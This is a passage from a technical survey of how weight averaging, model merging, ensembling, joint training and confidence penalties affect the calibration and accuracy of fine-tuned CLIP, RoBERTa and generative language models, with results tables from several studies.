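The right-hand side is the accuracy of picking one of the two models at random for each input. CLIP met this condition on ImageNet and all five shifted datasets at every α tested, for reasons that are still unknown.

For calibration, we also need to know what happens to the logits. Let *f*(α) be one logit of the averaged model, and suppose its second derivative along the line is roughly a constant *c*. Then

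$$f(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,f(0) + \alpha\,f(1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,c$$

If *c* is small, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the two models' logits. In the tiny network, *c* is 0.08 and the error at the midpoint is 0.01. Because *c* grows with the square of the distance between the models, moving the weights twice as far during fine-tuning makes the error about four times as large. When fine-tuning trains only a linear head, *c* is zero and the two methods give identical results.

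Suppose the original model favors answer A over answer B by a logit margin of 1, and the fine-tuned model favors B by 5. The average favors B by (5 − 1)/2 = 2, so confidence in B falls from 99% to 88%. If the original had also favored B by 1, the average margin would have been 3 and the confidence 95%. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most where fine-tuning has changed the model's answer. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it would give B the same confidence in both cases.

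Whether averaging helps depends on how well the original model handles the inputs in question. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two models' margins when only the head had been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned CLIP had larger margins on ImageNet, and the original had larger ones under distribution shift, so each had more influence on the averaged model's predictions for the data it handled better.

The same reasoning applies to averaging several fine-tuned models. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. They then built a "greedy soup" by adding models to the average in order of validation accuracy, keeping each one only if accuracy didn't fall. The soup reached 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 50.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model. Averaging the logits of all 72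 models gave almost the same accuracy (81.2% and 50.8%) but required running 72 networks.

The two methods were no longer equivalent when either model in a pair had been trained with a high learning rate. Averaging the logits then beat averaging the weights, probably because the two models no longer lay in the same low-loss region. The paper's analysis relates the difference between the two averages to the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models' weights and to the confidence of the predictions.

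### What averaging does to calibration

The WiSE-FT experiments measured accuracy, but Oh and colleagues also scored weight averaging on calibration. They averaged the original CLIP ViT-B/16 with models from four of the training methods in their comparison:

| Training method | ECE, ImageNet: alone → averaged (%) | ECE, shifted: alone → averaged (%) | Accuracy, shifted: alone → averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
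| Standard fine-tuning | 8.8 → 7.1 | 21.9 → 12.1 | 57.5 → 62.4 |
| LP-FT | 5.1 → 5.1 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 59.9 → 61.6 |
| FLYP | 6.4 → 7.7 | 18.4 → 15.3 | 59.4 → 63.4 |
| CaRot | 4.7 → 4.3 | 7.9 → 7.9 | 62.6 → 63.8 |

Averaging removed almost half of standard fine-tuning's calibration error under shift, but the error was still well above the original CLIP's 7.4%. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Under that assumption, average confidence on the shifted sets fell from about 79% to 74%. Accuracy rose by about the same amount, so roughly half of the improvement came from more correct answers and half from lower confidence.

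Temperature scaling had cut the same error to 12.6%, so the two repairs are about equally good on unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet itself, temperature scaling was better, with an ECE of 4.6% against 7.1% for averaging, but averaging also makes the model more accurate. Tu and colleagues found that the two repairs also work together.

The other rows show less benefit. Oh and colleagues chose α for each method by its ECE on ImageNet. This may explain why LP-FT barely changed, since its ImageNet calibration was already good and the best α may have been close to 1. (The search presumably didn't include α = 1, because FLYP's ECE on ImageNet got worse, and α = 1 would have left it unchanged.) A different rule for choosing α might have helped more under shift. For CaRot, averaging improved accuracy on unfamiliar pictures but not calibration, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 points.

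Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models is not a substitute for including the original model in the average. *Model soups* reports that this kind of averaging did not improve calibration, whereas averaging the models' outputs did.

### Averaging outputs instead of weights

An ensemble keeps both models and averages their outputs, so it doesn't need a low-loss path between their weights. The models can even have different architectures. However, an ensemble has to run two networks for every input.

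Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a standard model with one that does better on unfamiliar data. In several of their tests these were a fully fine-tuned network and a linear probe, and on ImageNet they were a fine-tuned CLIP and the original. They first gave each model its own temperature, chosen on in-distribution data so that average confidence equaled accuracy, and then averaged the probabilities:

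$$p(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\mathrm{std}}}{T_{\mathrm{std}}}\right)_{\!y} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\mathrm{rob}}}{T_{\mathrm{rob}}}\right)_{\!y}$$

The temperatures matter because without them an overconfident model dominates the average. In the earlier example, the original model gives B a probability of 27% and the fine-tuned model gives it 99%, so the plain average is 63% and the ensemble predicts B. Suppose logit growth has inflated the fine-tuned model's margin from 1 to 5. Its calibrated probability for B is then 73%, and the average is 50%, which favors neither answer.

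Across 11 natural shifts, the calibrated ensemble averaged 90.3% accuracy in-distribution and 74.5% out-of-distribution, compared with 88.7% and 65.2% for the standard models and 86.8% and 72.3% for the more robust ones. With three artificial shifts added, the ensemble's out-of-distribution accuracy was 74.7%. It was 73.1% without temperature scaling, and 72.1% when the ensemble's weights were chosen to maximize in-distribution accuracy.

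Despite these gains, the models were not well calibrated on unfamiliar data. After temperature scaling, the standard models had an average ECE of 1.6% in-distribution and 11.3% out-of-distribution, while the robust models had 2.3% and 6.8%. A standard model could be both more confident and less accurate than its robust counterpart on unfamiliar inputs.

The ensemble also did less well on the artificial shifts, which reverse a misleading cue. In one, most of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water, and the hard test cases show them over land. The standard model is confidently wrong on these shifts, and the ensemble's accuracy fell between those of its two members. Kumar and colleagues prove the same result for a simplified model. Averaging logits should have the same weakness, and so should averaging weights, which approximates it.

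### Merging a base language model with its aligned version

Companies turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through several stages of training, and they often publish the weights from before and after. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged such pairs to try to undo the damage this training does to calibration. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the training raised the ECE of Google's Gemma-3-12B from 2% to 53%, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the average confidence of Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%.

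Most of the merges used spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Straight-line averaging and a more elaborate merging method gave similar results. The mixing weight λ works like α, with 1 giving the aligned model. For Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Base accuracy (%) | Aligned accuracy (%) | Merged accuracy (%) | Aligned ECE (%) | Merged ECE (%) |
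|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning tasks (λ = 0.9) | 46.5 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| GPQA (λ = 0.7) | 31.5 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 6.5 |

On BBH, a 10% share of the base model removed more than half of the calibration error without lowering accuracy. The table somewhat overstates the benefit, though, because it uses a different λ for each test, and a deployed model can have only one. The choice of λ matters less for larger models. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best λ was around 0.4 to 0.5 and accuracy changed smoothly around it, while smaller models were more erratic. At both of these larger sizes, the best merge beat the aligned model by over 4 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

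The aligned models had mainly become more confident in general, so temperature scaling would probably also have removed much of the ECE. But it would not have raised accuracy or restored information about how opinions vary. On SimBench, which tests whether a model can predict the spread of people's answers to a question, the best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the aligned one.

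Merging also undoes some of the benefits of alignment training. Gemma models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic output as the base model's share increased. No merge was less safe than the base model, which anyone can download, but a merged model can still be less safe than the aligned assistant it replaces. Hu and colleagues recommend new safety tests for every merge.

### A failure on newly learned facts

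*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a new learning-rate schedule with baselines including weight averaging, which did badly. The researchers taught two language models invented facts about fictional authors and, in separate runs, chemistry or Galician. They measured the average change on four general tests and, for Qwen3-4B, also the change in the Brier score of the model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Brier scores below are multiplied by 100, and a positive change means worse confidence estimates.

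| Model and task | General tests, ordinary fine-tuning | General tests, WiSE-FT | Brier score, ordinary fine-tuning | Brier score, WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | −9.6 | −15.7 | +14.7 | +17.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | −10.9 | −11.0 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | −14.3 | −15.1 | +6.2 | +6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, new facts | −9.0 | −20.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | −9.6 | −4.5 | – | – |
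| Llama-3-8B, Galician | −8.5 | −9.1 | – | – |

Averaging clearly helped in one case, Llama on chemistry, where the model was as accurate on the new task as with ordinary fine-tuning. It made little difference in three other cases. On new facts, it made results worse for both models, although they still answered over 80% of the questions about the authors correctly.

The mixing weight α was 0.5 throughout, which also worked for CLIP and for the larger merged language models, so an unusual α doesn't explain the failure. The cause might be a drop in accuracy along the path between the original and fine-tuned weights. If accuracy at the midpoint is at least the average of the two endpoints, the averaged model can lose at most half as much as the fine-tuned one. Qwen lost 9.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning on the facts, so averaging that model with the original should have lost no more than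 4.8, but WiSE-FT lost 15.7.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the two rows may come from different fine-tuned models. Prashant and colleagues tuned each method separately, with learning rates of up to 0.0001, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the new task. Averaging halves every weight change, so this selection probably favored models whose weights had changed enough to reproduce the facts even after halving. Such models would have been more damaged before averaging, and further from the original model, where the error from curvature is larger.

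Averaging lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 50 points. This is hard to explain unless performance drops along the path between the original and fine-tuned weights, whichever fine-tuned model was used. For the averaged model's score to match the average of the two models' scores, the fine-tuned model would have had to lose 100 points, which is impossible unless the original's score was perfect. Averaging lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 37.8 points, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 7.2, compared with 19.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging therefore damaged how the model responds more than what it knows. This may partly explain the worse Brier score too, since a model has to follow an instruction to state its confidence.

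Hu and colleagues' merges show that averaging can still work after extensive training. It may be more likely to fail after repeated passes over a small set of unfamiliar facts at a high learning rate. Checking takes little compute. One can test the averaged model at a few values of α on tasks the original could already do, and discard it if its accuracy falls below a straight line drawn between the accuracies of the original and fine-tuned models.

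### Averaging during training

Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, updated like CaRot's teacher but after every step. Each update keeps a fraction β of the old average and takes the rest from the current weights. If the average starts at the original model, the original's share after *T* steps is β^*T*. In a run of 25,000 steps, that share is 8% for β = 0.9999 and 47% for β = 0.99997. The rest is an average of the weights during training, weighted toward the recent ones. Wortsman and colleagues point out that this is the same as applying WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^*T*, where the fine-tuned model is a running average that leaves out the original.

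Their results with CLIP were consistent with this. Changing β moved the model along nearly the same curve of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on shifted data as changing α did, and averaging the resulting model with the original again could make it more robust. A developer has to choose β before training, but can try another α afterwards by running only a new evaluation.

A running average of this kind doesn't prevent any damage, because the gradient steps are the same with or without it. It affects training only if the loss uses it, as CaRot's loss does by using a moving average of the weights as a teacher. That may be why CaRot had a lower ECE under distribution shift (7.9%) than averaging the original weights with those from standard fine-tuning (12.1%), although CaRot also used a different main loss.

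## RoBERTa fine-tuned to detect paraphrases

Averaging weights brings a model back towards the original after fine-tuning, while other methods keep it close to the original during training. A study by He and colleagues compared several of these other methods on RoBERTa, the small language model in Tomihari and Sato's experiments, to test whether a classifier that keeps more of its pretrained features is also better calibrated. On paraphrases from Twitter, the best method cut ECE from 10.1% to 1.3% without lowering accuracy.

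### Predicting hidden words

In pretraining, RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in text rather than continue it. Pretraining selects 15% of the tokens in a passage at random and replaces most of them with a blank. At each selected position, the model uses the text on both sides to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training uses log loss, so it rewards calibrated probabilities, as next-token prediction does.

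The original RoBERTa is fairly well calibrated at this task. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that was part of its pretraining data, ECE was 3.9% when the model had to predict the usual 15% of tokens and 4.3% when it had to predict half. On six other datasets, ECE ranged from 2.7% to 7.5% at the usual rate and from 4.8% to 10.1% when the model had to predict half the tokens. ECE was highest on Twitter text at every rate.

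These results suggest that the model's features contain information about uncertainty worth keeping, even for unusual or damaged text. They don't guarantee that a classifier built on the same features will be calibrated, because filling a gap is a different task from judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### Rising confidence during fine-tuning

He et al. gave RoBERTa a new classification head with two labels, "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase", and trained all the model's weights for three epochs on 363,871 pairs of Quora questions. During training, they tracked its confidence on new Quora pairs, on pairs of tweets, and on Wikipedia passages, for which neither label is correct.

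Average confidence rose throughout training on all three. It was highest on the Wikipedia passages, where it approached 100%. By the end, the model was right on 91.3% of Quora pairs, with an ECE of 2.4%, and on 86.2% of tweet pairs, with an ECE of 10.1%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 94% on the Quora pairs and 96% on the tweets, so it was more confident on the data where it was less accurate. (Some of the error on tweets may come from the labels. The dataset counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link, and tweets can share a link without saying the same thing.)

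Plots of the model's features suggest why. Before fine-tuning, text from different sources formed separate groups. Afterwards, examples from the same source were further apart, as classification requires, but the sources had become hard to tell apart. If a Wikipedia passage has features like those of an obvious paraphrase, the classification head will give it similarly high confidence. This differs from the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which the features of unfamiliar inputs hardly move. The plots are only suggestive, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances.

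Stopping early wouldn't solve the problem, because confidence was higher on Wikipedia than on either kind of sentence pair throughout training. Temperature scaling can't solve it either. With two possible answers, it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so the typical Wikipedia passage would still get higher confidence than the typical question pair.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, had already measured how much a single temperature improves calibration on the same data. The best temperature for their RoBERTa classifier was 1.39 on Quora and 2.79 on Twitter, which would lower a confidence of 99% to 96% and 84% respectively. The temperature fitted on Quora cut ECE from 2.3% to 0.9% on Quora, but only from 9.6% to 7.9% on Twitter.

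### Six ways to stay close to the original

Besides LoRA, two of the methods that He and colleagues compared freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones:

- Adapters are small trainable modules inserted after the main parts of each layer.
- Prefix tuning adds trained vectors to the inputs of each attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different words.

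The other three train all the weights but discourage them from losing what pretraining taught. The simplest is decay towards the original weights, which adds a penalty to the task's loss:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

Here *w*₀ stands for the original weights and λ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose there is one weight, and the task's loss alone is (*a*/2)(*w* − *w*₁)², so ordinary fine-tuning would end at *w*₁. With the penalty, training ends at

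$$w = \frac{a\,w_1 + \lambda\,w_0}{a + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a weight that matters a lot to the task (*a* = 9) moves 90% of the way to *w*₁, while one that matters little (*a* = 0.25) moves only 20%. Weight interpolation moves every weight the same fraction of the way.

Mixout is a random version of this pull. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) developed it because fine-tuning large language models on small datasets sometimes failed completely. At each training step, Mixout resets a random share *p* of the weights to their original values. It multiplies the changes in the remaining weights by 1/(1 − *p*), so that each weight's average stays the same. Suppose a weight has moved from 0.20 to 0.25 and *p* is 0.9, the value He and colleagues used. On average, the network uses 0.20 in nine steps out of ten and 0.20 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.70 in the other.

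The training loss is therefore low only if the network works well despite these jumps, and the jumps are smaller when the weights have moved less. For a quadratic loss with curvature *m*, Lee and colleagues show that the expected loss is

$$L(w) + \frac{m\,p}{2(1-p)}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

In the one-weight example, *m* equals *a*, and training ends at (1 − *p*)*w*₁ + *p**w*₀, the same value that weight interpolation gives with α = 1 − *p*. Real networks have more complicated losses and weights that interact, so the two methods don't generally give the same model.

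Joint training, He and colleagues' own method, makes the model practice filling gaps while it learns to classify. The encoder, meaning all the layers below the head, is shared between the original head for hidden words and the new one for paraphrases. The full loss is

$$L = -\log q(y \mid x) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid u_i)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid u_i)\bigr) \;+\; \beta\,\lVert f(x)\rVert$$

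The first term is the ordinary loss for the paraphrase label *y*. In the second, *u*ᵢ is a passage with a blank, and *p*₀ and *p* are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give for the missing word. If the original gives "car" 60% and "truck" 25%, this term is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives the same probabilities, whichever word the passage contains. The last term penalizes large features, and its effect resembles temperature scaling.

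CaRot also learns from a teacher, but its teacher gives probabilities for the same kind of answer the student is learning. The original RoBERTa had never classified paraphrases, so it has no paraphrase probabilities for the fine-tuned model to match. The KL term can therefore affect the classifier's confidence only indirectly, by keeping the shared features useful for predicting words.

### Results on Quora and Twitter

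| Method | Accuracy, Quora (%) | ECE, Quora (%) | Accuracy, Twitter (%) | ECE, Twitter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.3 | 2.4 | 86.2 | 10.1 |
| Full fine-tuning with temperature scaling (Desai and Durrett) | 91.1 | 0.9 | 86.7 | 7.9 |
| Adapters | 90.2 | 1.4 | 85.6 | 9.8 |
| LoRA | 88.5 | 1.1 | 85.5 | 8.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 87.7 | 1.5 | 85.3 | 8.0 |
| Decay towards original weights | 90.0 | 1.3 | 85.3 | 8.0 |
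| Mixout | 89.8 | 1.2 | 83.7 | 5.8 |
| Joint training on question text, no teacher | 90.4 | 0.6 | 86.7 | 6.5 |
| Joint training on Wikipedia, with teacher | 90.5 | 0.9 | 86.5 | 1.3 |

All the preventive methods improved calibration on both datasets. However, adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning and weight decay were no better than temperature scaling on Twitter, and all four were less accurate on Quora. Mixout helped more but lowered accuracy on Twitter by 2.5 points. Joint training on Wikipedia lowered accuracy on Quora by 0.8 points and did not lower it on Twitter.

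The jointly trained model was less confident on the unfamiliar Twitter data than on Quora, roughly in line with its accuracy, so joint training didn't simply lower its confidence on everything. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was between 89.6% and 91.4% on Quora and between 85.2% and 87.8% on Twitter, a drop of at least 1.8 points. Full fine-tuning, by contrast, had probably made the model more confident on the Twitter data.

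The 1.3% figure probably makes joint training look better than it is, though. He and colleagues chose its settings using validation data from both Quora and Twitter, but chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by accuracy on Quora alone. A developer with no labeled tweets couldn't tune joint training this way and might get a worse result.

### Constraining weights or outputs

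He et al. conclude that keeping a model's outputs close to the original model's may work better than keeping its weights close. Decay and Mixout improved calibration only when they pulled the weights strongly toward their original values, which in some cases kept the model from learning the task well.

A standard approximation shows how the two constraints differ. For a small change Δ in the weights,

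$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\Vert\,p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each weight affects the output probabilities. Suppose *F* is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and each moves by 0.1. Both add the same amount to the squared distance from the original weights, but the KL divergence is 0.5 for the sensitive weight and 0.00005 for the other. A penalty on distance restricts both equally, while a penalty on outputs leaves the second weight almost free to learn the new task.

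*F* also depends on the text used to compute it. A weight that hardly affects predictions about Quora questions may matter a great deal for encyclopedia articles, and a penalty computed on questions wouldn't protect it. He and colleagues tested this by varying both the text and the target for the hidden words:

| Text with hidden words | Target | ECE, Twitter (%) | ECE, HellaSWAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
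| The task's own training text | Actual words | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| The task's own training text | Original model's probabilities | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| Wikipedia | Actual words | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Wikipedia | Original model's probabilities | 1.3 | 5.2 |

On Twitter, changing the text made more difference than adding the teacher. With question text, joint training was 3 points more accurate than Mixout but no better calibrated. On HellaSWAG, a harder, shifted test of choosing how a described scene continues, Wikipedia text helped only in combination with the teacher, and the teacher made calibration worse when the text came from the task itself. Copying the original model's outputs is therefore not enough by itself, and the text should be broader than the task.

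The Wikipedia-trained model was also less confident on Wikipedia passages, but it had practiced on that source. For a fairer test, He et al. used passages from books, which neither model had practiced on during fine-tuning. The Wikipedia-trained model was again less confident than the one that had practiced on question text.

Research on forgetting offers some further support for constraining outputs, though neither of the two papers discussed here measured calibration. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much ability a model lost elsewhere. It explained 96% of the variation for a small image network and 71% for language models, while the size of the weight change was not a consistent predictor. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*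 (2026) found that on a set of biomedical questions, more divergence often went with less forgetting, though each comparison included only six models.

### Mixed results on two other tasks

He et al. repeated the comparison on two more tasks. In the first, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, with SNLI as the training data and the more varied MNLI as the shifted test. In the second, the model chooses how a scene continues, with SWAG as the training data and HellaSWAG as the shifted test.

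| Method | ECE, SNLI (%) | ECE, MNLI (%) | Accuracy, SWAG (%) | ECE, SWAG (%) | ECE, HellaSWAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 | 4.1 | 84.0 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| Full fine-tuning with temperature scaling (Desai and Durrett) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 82.5 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Adapters | 1.3 | 2.0 | 82.4 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| LoRA | 1.3 | 1.7 | 80.0 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.7 | 1.5 | 80.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
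| Decay towards original weights | 1.7 | 0.9 | 84.2 | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| Mixout | 1.7 | 1.1 | 83.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Joint training on Wikipedia, with teacher | 1.1 | 1.2 | 83.5 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| The same with label smoothing | 1.5 | 1.9 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

On MNLI, every preventive method beat plain fine-tuning, but temperature scaling did nearly as well as the best of them. On SWAG, the three methods that freeze the original weights were less accurate and worse calibrated than full fine-tuning. LoRA's ECE rose from 1.4% to 5.1%, yet it did well on HellaSWAG. General underconfidence could explain both results, because confidence that is too low on familiar questions may be about right on harder ones. Adapters were worse on both tests, so underconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

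The HellaSWAG results are weaker evidence for preserving pretrained features than the Twitter results, because methods that weren't designed to preserve them also did well on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett's label smoothing had an ECE of 2.1% there, although it raised ECE on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, had an ECE of 1.9% on HellaSWAG and 1.1% on SWAG, with accuracy only slightly below full fine-tuning. On Twitter, Mixup's ECE was 4.0%, lower than that of any other method except joint training on Wikipedia.

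On Quora, joint training took about twice as long as full fine-tuning, and Mixout took 2.4 times as long. The extra time matters little for a model that trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, but it would matter more for a modern language model.

### Later tests, including generative models

Later work confirms that training fewer weights isn't a reliable way to protect calibration. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) fine-tuned a larger RoBERTa on several language tasks. LoRA halved ECE on one task, from 7.2% to 3.6%, but raised it from 3.5% to 4.6% on another and from 10.4% to 12.4% on a third. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no significant difference in calibration between LoRA and full fine-tuning for hate-speech classifiers built on two generative models with 7 billion parameters.

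LoRA may sometimes lower confidence because it learns less. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026), RoBERTa had an average confidence of 96% after full fine-tuning and 76% after LoRA at the same learning rate. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so using a higher one might have narrowed this gap.

Joint training is harder to reproduce with generative models because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used public web text instead. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of tasks such as writing headlines. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on six general tests by 15.4 points. Adding one web passage per training example reduced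 the drop to 5.4 points, and also adding a weak KL penalty reduced it to 2.8, with about the same improvement on the new task.

These results suggest that the substitute text needn't match the original data exactly. It can also help with the new task, as *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports for instruction following, maths and code. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), however, a KL penalty computed only on the new task's answers didn't reliably prevent forgetting. These experiments repeat He and colleagues' result for abilities but not for confidence, because none of them measured calibration.

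Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, did measure uncertainty in generative models, with less encouraging results. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a series of multiple-choice and classification tasks. For each task, they set a probability threshold so that the answers above it included the right one 90% of the time. After training on later tasks, they checked how often the answers above the threshold still included the right one.

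| Method | Loss of accuracy (points) | Loss of coverage at the old threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Matching the earlier model's outputs | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Replaying 5% of earlier examples | 1.7 | 22.8 |

All three preventive methods at least halved the loss of accuracy, but most of the loss of coverage remained, and constraining outputs was hardly better than constraining weights. Unlike He and colleagues' test, this one used replayed examples from earlier fine-tuning tasks rather than pretraining-like text. It also kept an old threshold, which can fail when a model becomes less certain, even if the model is still calibrated. Choosing a new threshold with 200 labeled examples per task cut the loss of coverage to 1.8 points, so repair after training worked far better than prevention for tasks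 with known labels.

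## Language models fine-tuned on question answering

A generative language model answers questions by writing tokens, so it needs no new head. After pretraining, its token probabilities are usually well calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss used in pretraining and mainly changes the data. The model trains on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, often many times over, each with a single answer that the loss treats as certain.

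Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the right answer is A. The training target is 100% for A and zero for the rest. The derivative of log loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the target, which is −0.4 for A and 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 for the others. A training step therefore raises A's logit and lowers the other three, and the gradient reaches zero only when A's probability is 100%.

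Such targets don't have to make a model overconfident, because log loss still favors confidence that matches accuracy on the training questions. The model becomes overconfident when it is right more often on those questions than on the ones it faces later.

### Questions the model can already answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested how calibration depends on what the model knew before fine-tuning. They asked Llama3-8B each training question several times and sorted the questions into known and new by whether its answers were correct. They then used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science, to build six training sets of equal size, ranging from all new to all known.

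ECE rose with the share of known questions on OpenBookQA and two other test sets. It was already higher when one question in five was known than when none was. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. ECE showed the same trend in three other models, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

The model trained on known questions stopped improving in test accuracy after about 200 training steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% on right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy and confidence rose together in the model trained on new questions. After 600 steps, that model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the model trained on known questions.

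Wang and colleagues attribute this to the speed of learning. The model fits known questions almost at once, and further training only raises its confidence, which is the logit growth described earlier. The selection of questions probably contributes too. If the model's first choice is right on 80% of all questions, a training set of known questions includes only those where it is right, so the model minimizes its loss by always giving that choice 100% probability. New questions counteract this because the model's first choice on them is often wrong. But the effect may fade over many passes through the data, because the model eventually learns those answers as well.

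Deleting known questions does not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

### Restraining confidence only on known answers

The researchers' method, CogCalib, keeps all the questions but adds a penalty on confidence for the known ones:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[-\log p(y \mid x) \le t\bigr]\,L_{\mathrm{cal}}$$

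Here *y* is the right answer and α sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket equals 1 if the loss on the question is at or below a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. CogCalib uses low loss as a proxy for knowledge because asking every question several times during training would take too long. It updates *t* regularly, for example after each epoch, by checking which threshold best separates right from wrong answers on a sample of training questions.

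This test agreed with the slower sorting method about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 84% of the time on open-ended ones. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a loss below 0.69 means that the model gives the correct answer a probability above 50%, which guarantees that it is the model's first choice. In practice, "known" means that the model currently gets the question right, so the penalty covers more of the training set as the model learns.

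The penalty *L*_cal has three versions. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct answer slightly below 100%. Margin smoothing penalizes only logits that are more than a set margin below the largest one. The entropy penalty rewards spreading probability over more answers. The table gives ECE for Llama3-8B fine-tuned with LoRA. In Winogrande, the task is to choose which of two words completes a sentence. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions.

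| Training set | Plain LoRA (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | CogCalib, label smoothing (%) | CogCalib, margin (%) | CogCalib, entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
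| OpenBookQA, average of six shifted tests | 18.4 | 16.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 |

Accuracy on the five training tasks never fell by more than 0.6 points and rose by as much as 2.3. The other two tasks were open-ended: HotpotQA, which has general-knowledge questions, and a set of medical exam questions without their answer options. The label-smoothing version cut average ECE on six other tests from 19.8% to 8.8% after training on HotpotQA, and from 14.4% to 7.8% after training on the medical questions. Across tasks, the paper reports an average reduction in ECE of 57% for Llama3-8B.

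The advantage over temperature scaling is probably exaggerated, and the comparison with plain LoRA is more trustworthy. A temperature fitted on held-out questions from the same source usually removes most of the error, but here it removed only about a fifth. For the small Winogrande set, the researchers had only 80 questions to fit the temperature on. With the model trained on HotpotQA, temperature scaling even raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 12.7% to 40.7%.

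The version with the entropy penalty did worst of the three on OpenBookQA but best on the shifted tests, perhaps because the penalty made the model less confident in general.

Restricting the penalty to known questions also seems to matter, since accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied it to every question or to a random selection of the same size. They found that penalizing confidence on new questions interferes with learning them, which makes sense because the model still needs to move probability towards the right answer on those questions.

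### Label smoothing on instruction data

Label smoothing is older and simpler than CogCalib, and applies to every training token. With *K* possible answers and a smoothing rate β, the target for answer *k* is

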